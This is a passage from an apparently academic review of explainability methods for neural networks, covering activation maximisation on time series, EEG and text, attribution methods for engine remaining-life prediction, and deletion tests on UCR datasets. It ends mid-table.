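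The step size, the number of steps and the weight of each penalty interact, so Schlegel and colleagues ran a grid search over them. They describe the method as highly sensitive to these settings.

To find out whether the generated series resemble real ones, they used the Mahalanobis distance. For a single number, it is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. For several numbers, it also takes into account which of them usually move together:

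distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the real data and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each value varies and how the values vary together. For example, two neighbouring readings might each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.99. The pair (1, 1) then has a distance of about 1, because the readings often rise together. The pair (1, −1) has a distance of about 14, although both pairs are the same straight-line distance from the mean.

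Schlegel and colleagues measured this distance once on the network's activations and once on the signals. They compared their method with simpler versions of it and with the frequency-domain search of Ellis and colleagues (2021).

| Series | Activations, class 0 | Activations, class 1 | Signals, class 0 | Signals, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real series, largest distance | 5.18 | 4.61 | 55.5 | 33.9 |
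| Frequency-domain search | 1.36 | 1.38 | 23,842 | 54.3 |
| Smoothing and clamping, no penalties | 13.86 | 137.74 | 653 million | 75 million |
| Penalties in the objective | 3.92 | 3.54 | 18 million | 8 million |
| Sequence Dreaming, class centre | 1.63 | 1.32 | 124 million | 56 million |

Measured on the activations, the smallest distance of a real series is about 0.1, so Sequence Dreaming's results for the class centre fall well inside the real range. The versions that aim for high activation have distances of 8.41 and 3.53. But the search aimed for a chosen activation, so these distances mainly show that it reached it and are little evidence of whether the series resembles an engine recording.

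On the signals, every search except the one in the frequency domain gives results whose Mahalanobis distance from the real data is in the millions. Readings that are only modestly off can produce such distances. If neighbouring readings almost always move together, some combinations of readings hardly vary in the real data, and the Mahalanobis distance divides by that tiny variation. This makes a modest deviation look enormous, as with the pair (1, −1). Schlegel and colleagues consider the measure a poor fit for raw signals. Still, the results clearly break regularities that hold throughout the training data, even though the search usually starts from a real series.

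Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the network has learned patterns more abstract than those visible in the signals. They also suspect it has memorised some values. They think the frequency-domain result may mislead because it looks realistic even if the network uses non-periodic structures.

The rival explanation is that the search has produced inputs the network will never receive in practice. Training adjusts a network's responses only to inputs like the training series, so its responses to other inputs can be accidental. The high test accuracy gives this explanation some support, because whatever the network uses to classify 95 percent of real series correctly must be present in real series, whereas the generated ones are unlike all of them. A generated series could still exaggerate a pattern that real series contain in a weaker form, and neither distance can show whether it does. Testing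 this would require searching for the pattern in real recordings and measuring whether the network's score depends on it.

### Accelerometer signals with realistic activations

In *Preliminary Investigation of Visualizing Human Activity Recognition Neural Network*, Hara, Yoshimura and Maekawa (2019) applied activation maximisation to networks that take accelerometer data. They suppressed noise with a low-pass filter, which removes fast changes and keeps slow ones. Yoshimura later found that this filter often left unnaturally large amplitudes. He suspects that filtering at every step alters the waveform too much for a search that relies on small improvements.

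His alternative sets a threshold for each unit, two standard deviations above its mean activation on the training set. One constraint penalises activations above the threshold. Another, activation clipping, treats any higher activation as equal to the threshold, so raising the activation further does not improve the search objective. The method then looks for a response as strong as the unit's higher responses to real movement, rather than the strongest possible response.

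Yoshimura tested this on CNNs with three convolutional layers of 64 units each, which classified one-second windows of 30 readings from two public datasets. To check a generated signal, he compared the stretch with the highest activation with the most similar stretches in the training data. The table shows the mean squared difference for the dataset with 19 daily and sports activities, where a lower number means a closer match. The brackets give the number of units, out of 64, for which the search failed because it produced values above 10 G. The averages exclude these units.

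| Constraints | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | all failed | 3.24 (35.2) | 1.53 (36.8) |
| Penalty on size and total variation | 9.96 (2.4) | 4.88 (1.6) | 1.44 (24.6) |
| The same, with activation penalty | 6.64 (0.6) | 3.21 (1.4) | 2.01 (22.2) |
| The same, with activation clipping | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| The same, with both | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

Clipping accounts for almost all of the improvement. The signals also look plausible. Some resemble a downward slope that occurs when people climb stairs, and others a horn-shaped curve from cycling. First-layer units mostly produced slopes and flat lines, while third-layer units produced jagged, repeating shapes.

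The comparison lacks a control, which could be the same distance measured for real stretches of signal. If the scores are in squared G, a score of 0.32 means a typical difference of more than half a G per reading, which is large when about 95 percent of the data lie within 1.5 G. The check also measures realism rather than faithfulness, so a method that returned a common stretch of training data would get an excellent score whether or not the unit responded to it. Yoshimura's check on activations partly covers this gap, since the clipped signals usually bring a unit close to its threshold.

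Yoshimura also used the signals to judge how large a network needs to be. He trained networks with 4 to 128 units per layer and plotted their generated signals on a map that places similar shapes close together. One region of the map was nearly empty with 8 units per layer, but with 16, several units covered it and recognition accuracy came close to its maximum. This evidence is useful because it connects the generated signals with accuracy, which he measured independently of them.

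### Brain rhythms and sleep stages

EEG recordings are harder to generate than one-second accelerometer windows because they can be hundreds or thousands of time points long. *A Systematic Approach for Explaining Time and Frequency Features* reports that methods that adjust individual time points do not work well on signals this long.

Ellis and colleagues therefore searched over the frequency content of the signal. They trained a CNN to recognise sleep stages from EEG and generated a recording for each stage. The generated recordings contained rhythms that sleep researchers associate with these stages. They suggested that the network may have relied on eye and body movements to recognise waking. Schlegel and colleagues describe the checks as comparing the activations with those of real data, inspecting the recordings and their frequencies, and examining which frequencies were important.

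The waking result is more informative than the expected rhythms, because a person who adjusts the constraints until the pictures look right would favour known sleep rhythms but have no reason to favour movement artefacts. The researchers could confirm the waking result by removing those artefacts from real recordings and testing the same network again.

Truong and colleagues generated multichannel recordings directly, although *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures* later stated that nobody had extended the method beyond a single EEG channel. Their CNN, trained on data from a project with 1,574 participants, classified two-second recordings from 24 electrodes as male or female with 80.6 percent accuracy. To constrain the search, they penalised total variation and absolute values and applied small random shifts to the input. They stopped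 after 400 steps.

The researchers generated 20 recordings for each sex from different random starting values. Of these, only the male ones had a distinct peak at 7 to 8 cycles per second. To check this, the researchers compared real recordings that they had not used to adjust the network's weights, and found that males and females differed between 5 and 8 cycles per second and in the alpha band, around 10 cycles per second.

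The agreement shows that information about sex is available near the generated peak, but not that the network uses this information. A peak in the alpha band would have passed the same check. The 20 recordings also come from the same trained network, so their agreement with each other rules out only a chance effect of the starting values.

Truong and colleagues also searched the real data for the recordings that activated each class most strongly. One of the strongest examples for the female class showed large, slow drifts, probably from eye movements. So real inputs are not always easier to interpret than generated ones, and an input with an extreme score can be atypical of its class.

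### Generating words

Gradient ascent requires inputs that can change in small steps. A sensor reading can change from 0.50 to 0.51, but a word can only be replaced by another word. Gradient ascent can instead adjust the word's vector, but the resulting vector may not correspond to any word.

In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) measured how close the optimised vectors were to real words using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity to the nearest word was only 0.24.

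They then searched over mixtures of words instead. At each position in a phrase, every word in the vocabulary gets a weight, the weights add up to one, and the network receives the weighted average of the word vectors. Because the weights are continuous, gradient ascent can adjust them. The best mixture may still consist of many words, so they used Gumbel softmax. It adds random noise to the weights and gradually lowers a number called the temperature, which pushes the mixture towards a single word. Without the noise, two words with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1 would have weights of about 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1.

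Poerner and colleagues applied this to a model trained on picture captions, with one recurrent network that predicts the next word and another that predicts visual features of the scene. For each neuron, they compared the generated five-word phrase with the caption phrase that activated the neuron most. The table gives three of their examples, with the model's misspellings kept.

| Neuron | Best phrase in the captions | Activation | Generated phrase | Activation |
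|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual network, neuron 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 |
| Next word "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |
| Next word "race" | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |

The generated phrases reached significantly higher activations than phrases from the captions in both networks, while the simpler searches reached lower ones. A search over all combinations of known words includes every phrase in the captions, so the highest activation it could find can't be lower than theirs. The higher activations show that the search works well, but they don't show whether its results describe how the neuron behaves on ordinary sentences. Poerner and colleagues assume that a higher activation makes a phrase a better description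 of a neuron.

The phrases for the visual network rarely contain words such as "a" or "under", while some of those for next-word prediction keep "under an" in the right place. This difference can't be seen in the captions because people write them grammatically whether or not the network depends on grammar. The "race" neuron also appears to respond to motorcycles, although its best caption phrase mentions only a horse. Researchers could test this by measuring the neuron's response to new sentences about motorcycle racing.

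In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) optimised inputs for 924 neurons of the language model BERT without requiring the results to be words. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the most activating real word. Their average similarity to the nearest word was only 0.12, lower than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15). For 99.7 percent of the neurons, the nearest word was not the one that activated the neuron most.

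Baeumel and colleagues conclude that real words use only about 3 percent of a neuron's potential, so an explanation in words misses most of what the neuron encodes. The same figures also support the view that such an explanation misses little that matters, because in normal use BERT receives only vectors that come from its vocabulary, and a neuron's response to any other vector never affects the output. The 3 percent may also be too low for real text, because the comparison used single words and a full sentence might activate a neuron more strongly. When the researchers optimised an input for 250 to 450 neurons together, the results came close to words in meaning, which fits the view that single neurons are often the wrong unit to explain.

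### Recurrent networks

Most of this work concerns CNNs. The studies of recurrent networks that Shickel and Rashidi review usually searched real data instead. Exceptions include the caption model, which uses a simpler relative of the LSTM.

*Deep multi-stations weather forecasting* (Alaoui Abdellaoui and Mehrkanoon, 2020) used a related method on networks that combine convolution with LSTM memory. The networks forecast wind speed or temperature from ten days of weather in 18 European cities. A forecast has no class score, so the researchers maximised the inverse of the squared forecast error. If the measured wind speed was 10 miles per hour, any weather that leads to a forecast of 10 is a perfect solution, so the search finds one input that gives the right answer rather than the weather that generally leads the network to forecast strong wind.

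*Deep Motif Dashboard* (Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues, 2016) compared a CNN, a bidirectional LSTM and a combination of the two on predicting whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of 101 DNA letters. The researchers generated a sequence for each protein and compared it with a database of known binding patterns, which covered 57 of the proteins.

| Network | Average area under the ROC curve | Generated sequences that match the known pattern | Matches from gradient saliency |
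|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.902 | 19 of 57 | 49% |
| LSTM | 0.876 | 11 of 57 | 28% |
| CNN-LSTM | 0.925 | 13 of 57 | 34% |

Activation maximisation therefore works on an LSTM, though the results are less clear. The combined network was the most accurate but produced fewer matches than the CNN. This could mean that the search works poorly through an LSTM, but Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the combined network also uses relationships between patterns. Gradient saliency ranks the networks in the same order, so the difference may lie in the networks. However, both methods use gradients that pass through the LSTM, so they could share a weakness.

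### What could replace a deletion test

A deletion test requires a real input and an explanation that ranks its parts, so it does not fit an input generated by activation maximisation, which has no such ranking. Deleting parts of a generated input would prove little, because its values were optimised to raise the score and almost any large change will lower it.

Researchers can instead test the pattern on real inputs. For FordA, they could add the generated shape to real series from the other class, at a realistic amplitude, and count how many change predicted class. For the EEG network, they could filter out the rhythm at 7 to 8 cycles per second from male recordings and measure how far the male score falls. If the network uses the pattern in practice, these edits should change its predictions more than control edits do.

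If a test adds a shape to the signal, a suitable control is to add a pattern of the same size and smoothness, generated with the same settings from a network trained on shuffled labels. This pattern includes any effects of the constraints but no information about the real classes. If the test removes a rhythm, the control is to remove another frequency band of equal strength.

It is also useful to compare a generated input with a simple average of real inputs. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) describes a study of a convolutional speech recogniser by Krug and Stober. They generated an input for each letter, and also averaged the stretches of real speech that the network had assigned to that letter. The averages gave somewhat interpretable patterns. Activation maximisation has added nothing if the generated input predicts the network's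 responses to new recordings no better than such an average does.

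## Five explanation methods on a network that predicts aircraft engine life

The weather networks in the previous section predict a number, so activation maximisation has no class score to raise. Attribution methods also need adapting for such networks. In predictive maintenance, the number is often a machine's remaining useful life, the time until it fails. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz, 2023) compares five attribution methods on a CNN that makes this prediction for aircraft engines. It rates the explanations on eight scores and concludes that Grad-CAM is the most robust. However, its engine results favour LIME at least as much, and several of the scores are weak measures of faithfulness.

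### Explaining a number instead of a class

*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) explains why regression, which means predicting a number, needs different treatment from classification. A classifier has a decision boundary, so an explanation can show what moved the input to the "walking" side of it. Regression has no such boundary, so somebody has to choose a value to compare the prediction with. For example, a prediction that an engine will last another 60 flight cycles is high compared with 0 and low compared with 125.

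Letzgus and colleagues illustrate this with an auction in which one person bids 1,100 and another 900, and the higher bid sets the price. Compared with a price of zero, the Shapley values are 650 and 450, because either bidder alone would have raised the price far above zero. But if the seller would not have sold for less than 1,000, the price should be compared with 1,000, and the first bidder alone contributed the extra 100.

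We can compare the engine's predicted life with 0 to explain why it has not failed yet, or with 125 to explain why it will fail so soon. A technician looking for a worn part needs the second explanation. Yet LRP, integrated gradients and Shapley values usually explain the difference from zero, often without the user noticing.

To explain a prediction relative to a different reference value, SHAP and integrated gradients need a background input for which the network predicts that value. Many inputs may meet this condition, and each can give a different explanation. With LRP, subtracting 125 from the output only changes a constant in the last layer, so the inputs' relevance stays essentially the same. Letzgus and colleagues propose retraining the network around the reference value or rewriting its last layers so that the comparison becomes part of the calculation.

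An advantage of regression is that attributions that add up to the prediction share its unit, so a pressure sensor can account for minus 20 cycles. Gradient saliency doesn't have this advantage, because slopes do not add up to the prediction.

*SurvCF(t)* (Karazian, Magnússon and Lindgren, 2026) searches for a counterfactual explanation, which is a small and plausible change to a machine's operating history that would increase its predicted lifetime. Running the network on the altered history shows whether the prediction increases, but not whether the real machine would have lasted longer.

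### The engine network and Grad-CAM

Solís-Martín and colleagues used N-CMAPSS, a dataset made with NASA software that simulates jet engines from a healthy state until they fail. Each input window has 20 signals at 160 time points, or 3,200 values. The signals include altitude, fuel flow, and temperatures and pressures inside the engine. The researchers rescaled each signal to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their network had 16 convolutional layers, and its predictions were off by an average of 7.7 cycles.

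They explained 256 windows with gradient saliency, LRP, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. They ran LIME and SHAP with five kinds of replacement values each: zero, one, the average of the replaced segment, and two kinds of random noise. This made 13 settings across the five methods.

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average slope of the output with respect to that map. Suppose two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At a point in the signal where their values are 4 and 5, the importance is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. Where the values are 1 and 5, the sum is −0.5, and Grad-CAM sets it to zero. In classification, this removes evidence against the class. In a network that predicts engine life, a negative sum means this part of the signal shortens the predicted life, so the standard formula discards the signs of wear a technician looks for.

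Solís-Martín and colleagues kept this step but changed the weights. They added one term that averages the slopes over time only and another that averages them over the signals only. They tried 121 combinations of strengths for these terms and compared the convolutional layers. The second layer gave the best result, although researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last. Maps from later layers cover larger regions, and the team suspects that these include many irrelevant readings.

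This search gave Grad-CAM far more chances than the other methods, which each had either one setting or five. The researchers apparently chose the best version using the same 256 windows as in the comparison, which would favour Grad-CAM further.

### The eight scores

In the table, p is the prediction error on the original window and e is the error after removing the unimportant inputs. An input counts as important if its importance is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all importance values, with at most 100 inputs counted.

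| Score | What it measures | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Do equal inputs get equal explanations? | Share of cases in which they do |
| Separability | Do different inputs get different explanations? | Share of cases in which they do |
| Stability | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Rank correlation of distances between inputs with distances between explanations |
| Selectivity | How fast does the error grow when the most important inputs go first? | Area under the error curve |
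| Coherence | How much does removing unimportant inputs change the error? | Size of p − e |
| Completeness | How large is the new error relative to the old one? | e / p |
| Congruency | How much does coherence vary between windows? | Standard deviation of coherence |
| Acumen | Do important inputs become unimportant once replaced? | 1 − average of (new rank / number of inputs), where the least important input ranks first |

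For example, if the network is off by 8 cycles on each of two windows, removing the unimportant inputs might raise the first error to 10 and leave the second at 8. Coherence is then 2 for the first window and 0 for the second, completeness is 1.25 and 1, and congruency is 1 across both windows. If every important input drops to rank 320 out of 3,200 after its replacement, acumen is 0.9. Random ranks would give about 0.5.

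The table below shows Solís-Martín and colleagues' results except for separability, which was 0.999 for saliency and 1.000 for the other methods. The last column is their average of all eight scores.

| Method | Identity | Stability | Selectivity | Coherence | Completeness | Congruency | Acumen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.000 | 0.055 | 0.434 | 0.174 | 0.972 | 0.163 | 0.516 | 0.539 |
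| LRP | 1.000 | −0.037 | 0.599 | 0.180 | 0.967 | 0.165 | 0.495 | 0.546 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.000 | 0.653 | 0.702 | 0.196 | 0.948 | 0.170 | 0.435 | 0.638 |
| LIME, zero | 1.000 | 0.554 | 0.835 | 0.160 | 1.017 | 0.146 | 0.753 | 0.683 |
| LIME, one | 1.000 | 0.349 | 0.728 | 0.184 | 0.969 | 0.166 | 0.069 | 0.558 |
| LIME, segment mean | 0.004 | 0.130 | 0.569 | 0.173 | 0.962 | 0.161 | 0.685 | 0.461 |
| LIME, normal noise | 0.008 | 0.131 | 0.572 | 0.173 | 0.960 | 0.162 | 0.677 | 0.460 |
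| LIME, uniform noise | 0.012 | 0.109 | 0.560 | 0.166 | 0.960 | 0.162 | 0.577 | 0.443 |
| SHAP, zero | 1.000 | 0.226 | 0.800 | 0.152 | 1.010 | 0.149 | 0.761 | 0.637 |
| SHAP, one | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.692 | 0.173 | 0.969 | 0.169 | 0.349 | 0.569 |
| SHAP, segment mean | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.582 | 0.120 | 0.973 | 0.152 | 0.505 | 0.421 |
| SHAP, normal noise | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.581 | 0.116 | 0.968 | 0.150 | 0.501 | 0.419 |
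| SHAP, uniform noise | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.581 | 0.125 | 0.961 | 0.162 | 0.503 | 0.420 |

### How much the replacement value decides

For selectivity, the replacement value matters far more than the choice between LIME and SHAP. LIME's score ranges from 0.560 with uniform noise to 0.835 with zero, while LIME and SHAP differ by at most 0.036 when they use the same replacement value. Comparing LIME using noise with SHAP using zero would therefore make SHAP look much better, and swapping the replacement values would reverse the result.

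Zero may do so well because of how the selectivity test works. Solís-Martín and colleagues give setting an input to zero as their example of removing it, and they used zero for every method except LIME and SHAP. If the test also used zero for these two, the versions of LIME and SHAP that replace inputs with zero had already measured almost exactly what the test measures, as occlusion had in the deletion test on film reviews. The test also has no random control, so it is unclear whether a selectivity of 0.56 is better than the score from removing inputs at random.

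SHAP's identity score is 1.000 when the replacement value is zero or one, and 0.000 when it is the segment mean or noise. The failure with noise is easy to explain, because each run draws new values. But the segment mean, like zero, is the same in every run, so the replacement value alone can't explain the mean's score of 0.000. Something else in the software must differ between these settings.

The study's other two datasets, on bearings and batteries, raise the same doubt. LRP involves no random draws, so it should always pass the identity test, but it scored 1.000 on the engines, 0.441 on the batteries and 0 on the bearings. The score therefore seems to depend partly on the implementation. Fixing the random numbers would let LIME and SHAP pass with any replacement value, without making their explanations more faithful.

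### Whether Grad-CAM comes first

Grad-CAM has the highest value for five of the eight scores: identity, separability, stability, coherence and congruency. Solís-Martín and colleagues base their verdict for the engine data on this result. Six other settings tie with Grad-CAM on identity and eleven tie with it on separability, so these two scores don't distinguish it from the main alternatives.

Coherence and congruency are a bigger problem. Coherence is the change in error when the inputs that an explanation marks as unimportant are removed, so a good explanation should score near zero. Congruency is the spread of these changes, and a low value means that the explanation works equally well on every window. By these definitions, Grad-CAM ranks last on both. Yet the researchers mark the highest value as best, and they call Grad-CAM's low values on the battery data bad.

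But the test may not have followed the written definition. At most 100 of the 3,200 inputs can count as important, so removing the others would erase at least 97 percent of the window. That should change the errors a great deal, but completeness stays between 0.948 and 1.017. A figure caption also describes the altered signal as based on the most important regions. If the test removed the important inputs instead, high coherence would be good, although high spread still would not be.

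The table counts first places, including ties, for the three settings with the highest averages.

| Way of counting | Grad-CAM | LIME, zero | SHAP, zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value always best | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Lowest coherence and congruency best | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Only lowest congruency best | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Published average | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average with coherence and congruency subtracted from 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

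LIME with zero ranks first in every row except the one on which the researchers based their verdict. It also has a higher published average than Grad-CAM on both the engines and the batteries. Grad-CAM has the highest average only on the bearings, at 0.542 against 0.533 for SHAP with one.

Completeness does not support Grad-CAM either. Solís-Martín and colleagues describe its value of 0.948 as close to the maximum, but it is the lowest of the 13 and the furthest from 1, the value that would mean the error was unchanged. On the battery data, coherence and completeness add up to 1.00 for 11 of the 13 settings. In those settings, a higher value of one means a lower value of the other, so a scoring system that treats high values of both as good rewards opposite results.

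These results don't show that LIME with zero is the most faithful method. It may lead in selectivity because its replacement value matches the one used in the test, and the average combines correlations, error ratios and standard deviations as if they were on the same scale. Identity, separability and stability are consistency checks, and an explanation that repeated the input window would score a perfect 1 on all three. Under the written definitions, Grad-CAM leads only on these three scores.

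Acumen, a measure introduced in this study, does reveal a weakness in Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM scores 0.435, so the inputs it rated important still rank slightly above the middle after they are replaced. It may partly mark positions in the window rather than what happens there. Solís-Martín and colleagues highlight this result, though LIME and SHAP with 1 as the replacement value score even lower.

### Ranking engine sensors with SHAP

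*Remaining Useful Life Prognosis for Turbofan Engine Using Explainable Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2020) explains a network with three convolutional layers, three LSTM layers and two bidirectional LSTM layers. The network was trained on C-MAPSS, an older collection of simulated engines with 21 sensors, and its typical error (root mean squared error) was 10.41 cycles.

Hong and colleagues used DeepSHAP to estimate each sensor's contribution for 100 test engines. The two most important inputs were the pressure at the outlet of the high-pressure compressor and the ratio of fuel flow to that pressure. They concluded that maintaining this compressor may affect the engine's life.

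This is plausible, but the ranking doesn't establish it. One of the two inputs is part of the other, so the network could get much the same information from either. SHAP also describes how readings affect the prediction, not how maintenance would affect the engine. A positive Shapley value shows only that the sensor's reading raised the prediction relative to the background recordings, but Hong and colleagues read it as a sign that managing the component properly can preserve the engine's life.

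Hong and colleagues checked the explanations only by comparing them with a regression tree from an earlier study, a model that predicts through a series of yes-or-no questions. Of the three sensors that mattered most in the tree, SHAP ranked one first and another eleventh. The tree's typical error was 36.08 cycles, more than three times the network's, so the two models must work differently, and a faithful explanation of one need not match the other. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the gap in accuracy and advise against treating SHAP's explanation as absolute. They could have replaced the top-ranked sensors' readings in the test data and measured how much the predictions changed.

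Some recent studies of machine wear and remaining life still leave out such a test. *CARLE* (2025) uses LIME and SHAP to explain a bearing-wear model at two test points that the researchers selected, one early and one late in the wear. *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) uses a language model that predicts engine life and explains its predictions in words. The paper presents these explanations as an advantage over ordinary regression models but does not systematically evaluate their quality.

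*Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) notes that maintenance staff may need to locate a fault, judge how serious it is or choose a repair, and that the field has not agreed on which explanations serve these purposes. A ranking of sensors might help staff locate a fault, but it doesn't show which repair to choose.

### Finding machine faults in vibration with LRP

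Recognising a fault is a classification task, so the healthy machine is a natural comparison for the explanation. Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, applied LRP, Grad-CAM and LIME to CNNs with two convolutional layers. The networks received the strength of each vibration frequency as a machine gradually sped up. Vibrations from rotating parts rise in frequency with the machine's speed, while its resonances stay at the same frequency.

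They first built artificial signals with a known difference between the classes. Every signal contained two constant tones and a tone of rising pitch, which stood for the rotation. In one class, they cut off the peaks of the rising tone. This adds overtones, which are weaker tones at higher frequencies that rise with the main one. A good explanation should therefore mark the overtones and not the constant tones, which occur in both classes. The network classified all of these signals correctly.

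The constant tones make this a useful test because they carry no information about the class. A network with perfect accuracy is therefore unlikely to rely on them, and an explanation that marks them is probably wrong. The overtones provide weaker evidence, because the network may need only one of them.

Mey and Neufeld compared the maps by eye. They showed only positive relevance and used a logarithmic colour scale to reduce visible noise. They also preferred the basic version of LRP because its maps were clearer. This could favour the wrong method, since a noisy map is correct if the network relies on scattered details.

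For LIME, they replaced a band of frequencies with the same band from a signal of the opposite class, which avoids artificial zeros and compares a faulty machine directly with a healthy one. The results still depended strongly on the number of segments and features, so they averaged the maps over many settings.

They then applied the methods to recordings from a motor unbalanced with weights. The best network reached 99.66 percent accuracy. Engineers know which frequencies an imbalance should affect, but the frequencies the network actually uses are no longer known. The two recordings for each strength of imbalance came from the same machine, and Mey and Neufeld warn that such networks may fail on another, identically built machine. An explanation that marks an irrelevant resonance could therefore be correct and reveal a flaw in the network.

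*A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) skips this step. It applies LRP to a network that predicts the life of bearings. The heatmaps mark peaks and fluctuations, and the paper concludes that the network relies on physically relevant features and is therefore more trustworthy. This does not follow, because in the ECG study by Gumpfer and colleagues, LRP with the epsilon rule favoured tall peaks even where the diagnosis depended on a flat stretch.

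### Measuring the change in predicted life

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, ran deletion tests on networks that predict engine life. They measured how far the prediction moved, whereas Solís-Martín and colleagues measured the change in error. In regression, these two measures can give opposite results. Suppose an engine has 50 cycles left, the network predicts 60, and removing the most important inputs lowers the prediction to 45. The prediction moved by 15 cycles, which supports the explanation, but the error fell from 10 to 5, which would count against the explanation in the selectivity test.

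Nguyen and colleagues trained a CNN, an LSTM and a small transformer on C-MAPSS, using windows of 30 cycles and capping remaining life at 125 cycles. The LSTM was the most accurate, with a typical error of 15.5 cycles on the simplest set of engines. They explained the LSTM with integrated gradients and occlusion, and the transformer with its own attention weights.

The deletion test, run on 40 test engines, sets the 20 percent of inputs with the highest attribution to zero. The insertion test does the reverse, starting from a window of zeros and restoring the top 20 percent. If an explanation is good, the prediction should change a lot after deletion and be close to the original after insertion. The last two columns give the rank correlation between explanations before and after adding slight noise to the input, and between explanations of two LSTMs trained from different random starting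 values.

| Method and network | Change after deletion, in cycles | Gap after insertion, in cycles | Agreement under noise | Agreement between two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, LSTM | 35.8 | 11.7 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion, LSTM | 35.3 | 10.7 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention, transformer | 12.6 | 39.1 | 0.98 | – |

All three methods are equally stable under noise, but attention does far worse at deletion and insertion. This is direct evidence that stability, the one score on which Grad-CAM clearly led, is a poor indicator of faithfulness. Two networks trained on the same data also received noticeably different explanations, as in the ECG study by Arends and colleagues, so a ranking from one network is weak evidence of what wears out an engine.

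The comparison between attention and the other methods is less conclusive than it looks, partly because the methods explain different networks. The transformer may react less to missing inputs in general, and testing all three methods on it would have removed this difference. Attention also gives every sensor the same value at a given time, so deleting the top-ranked 20 percent of inputs erases all sensor readings from six of the 30 cycles. Because engines wear slowly, the remaining 24 cycles may contain nearly the same information.

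The test also has no random control, so it is unclear how much of the 35-cycle shift would come from replacing any fifth of the inputs. Integrated gradients and occlusion may have an advantage because they use zero as their replacement value, as the deletion test does.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the deletion test on engines that operate under six conditions. Deleting the inputs that occlusion picked moved the prediction by 61 and 52 cycles on two sets of these engines, compared with 42 and 35 for integrated gradients. The two methods had tied on the simpler engines. Zero stands for each sensor's average, and an average over six operating conditions may not match any of them. Integrated gradients also depends on blends of these averages with the real input, and the blends may be unlike any window in the training data.

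## Deletion tests on public time-series datasets

The deletion tests on engine networks covered one kind of machine and had no random control. Broader tests use public collections such as the UCR archive, which holds more than 100 sets of labelled time series, from engine recordings to heartbeats. In these tests, altering random readings can reduce a network's accuracy as much as altering the readings an explanation ranks highest. The same test can also work for one class of signals and fail for another.

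### Four ways to alter a signal

Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019) ran the first deletion tests on time-series classifiers in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*. They used nine UCR datasets and a heartbeat dataset. On each, they trained a small CNN with one convolutional layer of three kernels and a network with an LSTM layer of 100 cells. If a dataset's original paper had proposed a residual CNN, they trained that too.

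They explained every test series with gradient saliency, LRP, DeepLIFT, LIME and SHAP. They counted a reading as important if its relevance was above the 90th percentile for its series, so at most 50 of the 500 readings in a FordA series were important. They then altered the important readings in one of four ways. The last column shows how each change affects the toy signal 2, 9, 3, 4 if the third reading is important and a segment has two readings.

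| Alteration | What happens | Toy signal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The reading becomes zero | 2, 9, 0, 4 |
| Inverse | The highest reading minus this reading takes its place | 2, 9, 6, 4 |
| Reversed segment | The segment that starts at the reading runs backwards | 2, 9, 4, 3 |
| Segment mean | Every reading in the segment takes the segment's average | 2, 9, 3.5, 3.5 |

Schlegel and colleagues added the two segment alterations because a network may rely on a slope or a dip, which can remain when only individual readings change.

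Their random control alters the same number of readings at random positions.

### What the results support

The table gives the loss of accuracy, averaged over the datasets.

| Network and alteration | Saliency | LRP | DeepLIFT | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, zero | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CNN, inverse | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| CNN, reversed segment | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
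| CNN, segment mean | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| LSTM, zero | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| LSTM, inverse | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| LSTM, reversed segment | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| LSTM, segment mean | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Residual CNN, zero | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
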